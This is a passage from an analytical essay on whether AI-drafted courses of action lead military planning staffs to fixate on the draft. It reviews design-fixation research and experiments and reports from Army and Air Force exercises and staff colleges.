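Only one person had left out these arrangements when working by hand, so most of those four had apparently thought of them and then given them up. In one procedure, people had to choose either their own whole list or Weasel's, which would force some of them to drop good ideas. This looks more like deference to the program than fixation in the usual sense, because people who have written an idea down have clearly thought of it. A brigade staff that sketches the road bridge before opening the draft has protected itself against overlooking the bridge, but it could still discard the sketch after seeing the draft.

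Weasel's users were predicting an enemy's actions rather than planning their own, and they saw a list of options instead of one finished plan. Hayes and colleagues suggest that an incomplete list may be less dangerous than a single risky solution, such as the route between the two thunderstorms. If so, their experiment may understate the harm a poor draft could do.

The U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports a recent experiment that suggests how much room for improvement there may be. In it, 97 percent of the COAs from the best AI system were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 percent of those that people wrote. But the Air Force picked the best AI system for this comparison, and the experiment doesn't show how people's plans change after they read a machine's. The prediction would be wrong if weak staffs wrote no better plans with a sound draft than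 without one.

Such a staff might still lose variety. It might brief three competent boat crossings, when it would otherwise have briefed one competent crossing, one confused landing and one attack on the bridge that had no chance of success.

### How a staff differs from the people in the experiments

Most participants in the fixation experiments worked alone. A brigade staff includes an engineer, an intelligence officer, an artillery officer and others, each of whom may think first of a different crossing. This variety should weaken fixation, provided they form their ideas before they read the draft. If they read it together and the senior officer likes it, the group could strengthen fixation instead. The design experiments with student teams don't establish which effect is larger.

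*Decision Making Under Uncertainty and Time Stress* (Leddo, O'Connor and colleagues, 1996) gives some idea of what a second officer adds. Between 1988 and 1990, the researchers studied 56 Army officers who worked alone or in pairs on a division's next operation. Pairs more often discovered that a strong enemy tank army had moved into their sector (11 of 17 pairs, compared with 4 of 14 individuals). They also considered more COAs (an average of 3.3, compared with 2.4), but that difference could be due to chance. Officers were paired according to their schedules, not at random.

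Staffs must also produce distinguishable COAs, a requirement most designers in the experiments didn't have. This works against fixation, though perhaps only weakly, since people inventing toys copied the examples even when the researchers wanted different ideas. An officer can move the crossing two kilometers upstream and feel that the second COA is now different. War on the Rocks (2026) describes the same problem with AI-generated target lists, where other options may never reach the reviewer or may be options in name only. The requirement would help most if someone asked whether the three COAs would fail for the same reason, as the three boat crossings do when the floating bridge sinks.

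### What a wargame can hide

A wargame can expose a bad draft, but the staff chooses the enemy's moves. In Leddo and colleagues' study, half of the individuals and pairs had an intelligence display and a program that predicted the outcome of any course of action (COA) they entered. Officers who used these aids, neither of which wrote a plan, considered an average of 4.3 COAs, compared with 1.8 for officers without them.

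The comparison is somewhat biased toward the aids. Every COA that an officer ran through the program counted as one he had considered, so aided officers had an extra way to raise their totals. Five of the 18 individuals or pairs who could have used the aids chose not to, and the researchers excluded them from the comparison. Still, the result suggests that a tool for testing people's own ideas can widen their search, whereas a finished answer tends to narrow it.

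Considering more COAs didn't lead the pairs to better decisions. All eight pairs that used the aids chose to attack, although six had found the tank army. Seven of the nine pairs without aids chose to defend, which the researchers judged to be the right decision given the enemy's strength. Many of the aided pairs had left some enemy units out of the wargame, arguing that those units wouldn't join the fight. The brigade's staff could do the same by wargaming the crossing at the bend without the enemy's reserve. A wargame is therefore a better safeguard when somebody who has no stake in the plan plays the enemy.

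### When staying close to the draft is reasonable

Design researchers often score ideas on how unusual they are, but commanders value soundness over novelty. This pushes officers to stay close to any draft that appears to work. It also makes staying close less harmful, because three versions of the best crossing may serve the commander better than one good plan and two unusual ones that fail. Staying close to the draft does harm when the draft is inferior, when circumstances change and the brigade needs a different plan, or when the enemy has learned what the tool usually proposes.

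The last difference is that a staff may fixate without any AI. In one of Leddo and colleagues' earlier studies, officers without aids often kept their first course of action even when another was better. While developing Weasel, Hayes and colleagues saw even expert analysts overlook possible enemy actions in laboratory studies and training exercises. Some fixated on an assumption and forgot to question it when the situation changed. If the brigade's commander would have said "boats, at the bend" without seeing an AI plan, the difference between staffs with and without AI shrinks.

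This last point weakens some predictions more than others. The AI draft's features should still show up in later plans, because staffs without the draft would fixate on features of their own ideas instead. The prediction that staffs will consider fewer kinds of plan is harder to carry over, since many staffs may already consider only a few.

### What staffs and schools reported in 2025 and 2026

Military users wrote a good deal about AI planning in these two years, but none of the accounts below measured fixation by counting the kinds of COA that staffs produced or the features they copied from a draft.

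The 3rd Brigade of the 101st Airborne Division came closest to a deliberate safeguard when it took AI tools to a large exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana, in April 2026. Three of its staff officers describe the exercise for the Modern War Institute. AI extracted tasks from the division's order and helped with mission analysis, but the plans officer, the commander and the operations officer worked out the courses of action at the map without it. The plans officer then talked through the plan for twenty minutes while software transcribed him, and thirty minutes later the staff had a first draft of the order. The brigade completed three full orders this way, each in about 23 hours.

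The brigade's members give different reasons for keeping AI out of COA development, and none of them mentions fixation. The three officers argue that deciding how to fight is the commander's responsibility. Their commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, gave a more practical reason. Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026) quotes him as saying that language models "don't really understand three-dimensional space." A brigade that kept AI out only for that reason might let it in if models improved in that respect.

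Their arrangement avoids the situation in the river case, because no AI draft exists when the officers are choosing among kinds of plan. But it may carry a smaller risk, because a polished order that appears half an hour after the plans officer finishes speaking could settle the staff on his first idea. The brigade's executive officer partly addressed this by asking an AI tool for hard questions about the plan, such as what would happen to the artillery schedule if the main attack broke through thirty minutes early, and taking them to a staff meeting. Such questions may expose a weak plan without introducing another one.

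Bell said the time saved went into wargaming. But the brigade had no comparison group, so we can't tell whether its COAs were more varied. The officers also report that their section chiefs caught wrong unit names, invented control measures and travel times off by up to an hour. They credit training and discipline for this, but the list includes only mistakes that somebody noticed.

A second case reported by the War College shows that an early AI recommendation doesn't always anchor a team. According to Wilcox and Metcalf, student strategists in an exercise on July 1, 2025 had to propose a US response to a Chinese cyberattack, and their final proposal was much less aggressive than the AI's first recommendation. But neither the students nor the AI brought up Taiwan, which the instructor considered a serious omission. The scenario hadn't mentioned Taiwan, and the instructor had noticed other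 students leaving it out since it faded from the news. The AI probably didn't cause the omission, but it didn't correct it either. Similarly, an AI-drafted river-crossing plan could overlook the road bridge if the order never mentions it.

Students at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College rarely used AI in the way that worries fixation researchers. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) draws on surveys and usage records from four exercises in the 2024–25 school year. Students used a language model mostly during mission analysis and less later, partly because they preferred to settle questions by talking with each other. They also used it more outside their own specialties. An artillery officer said he was much more eager to use it when he had to play a logistics or information planner. An officer in that position has the most to gain from a good draft but is also the least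 likely to notice if something is missing from it.

Chapa and Cantu want planning teams to compare their analysis with AI recommendations at set checkpoints in every step. The precedents give this some support, as long as the team has first written down its own analysis. Weasel's users show that even then a team could abandon good ideas too readily.

*Designing AI Integration* (Noll and McConnell, 2026) describes a group of students at the Army's staff college who had no intelligence officer and used Claude to judge which of five enemy COAs was under way. Over 40 incoming reports, the students disagreed with Claude, giving more weight than it did to the enemy's bridging equipment, which pointed to a different line of attack. They let Claude continue with its own assessment as a contrary view. This shows that students can resist an AI's judgment, but the exercise supplied all five COAs, so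 nobody had to think of one that was missing. *Enhancing Mission Analysis*, which reports the college's other experiment, raises the concern that staffs may accept fluent AI text too easily, but the experiment didn't test for this.

*AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It’s Not* (Denzel, 2026) describes nearly the opposite of reading one early draft. Denzel, a planner at US Forces Japan, reports that his team had language models generate several competing descriptions of the command's purpose, then looked for where each one broke down. Denzel says this exposed plans that only appeared to be different. A brigade could test its three crossings the same way. But he has also seen staffs accept a coherent AI recommendation in place of a real decision, and he warns that such plans can look "good enough" to brief too soon. He is reporting his own experience, without measurements.

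Experiments with AI planning tools have mostly measured speed and performance. *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy* (Henley, 2025) reports that machines in the Air Force's DASH-2 experiment generated thirty times as many options as teams of people. Breaking Defense (2025) adds that some of the AI's attack plans wouldn't have worked. Neither account gives the number of different kinds of plan among the options, so they could all be variations on one approach, such as crossing by boat.

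*Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making* (Price, Coutino and colleagues, 2025) studied ten employees of a simulation company, none with military experience, as they guarded a simulated site with and without an AI assistant. One language model wrote a complete course of action at the start, but the participants saw only suggestions for the next step. They spent about a fifth of their time looking at the assistant, and when threats came quickly, they investigated 67 percent of them with it and 84 percent without it, which suggests that the assistant distracted them. The paper also reports "fixation duration," which is how long people's eyes rested on part of the screen and is unrelated to design fixation.

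The number of officers needed may be one reason nobody has measured fixation in staffs. A staff produces one set of COAs, so it counts as a single participant however many officers it has. For example, staffs without a draft might average 2.2 kinds in three COAs and staffs with one might average 1.7, with staffs typically differing from their group's average by about 0.7. A researcher would then need around 30 staffs in each group for a good chance of detecting the difference, or about 300 officers in total at five per staff. No single brigade could supply that many, but a staff college that already divides its students into groups for the same exercises might.
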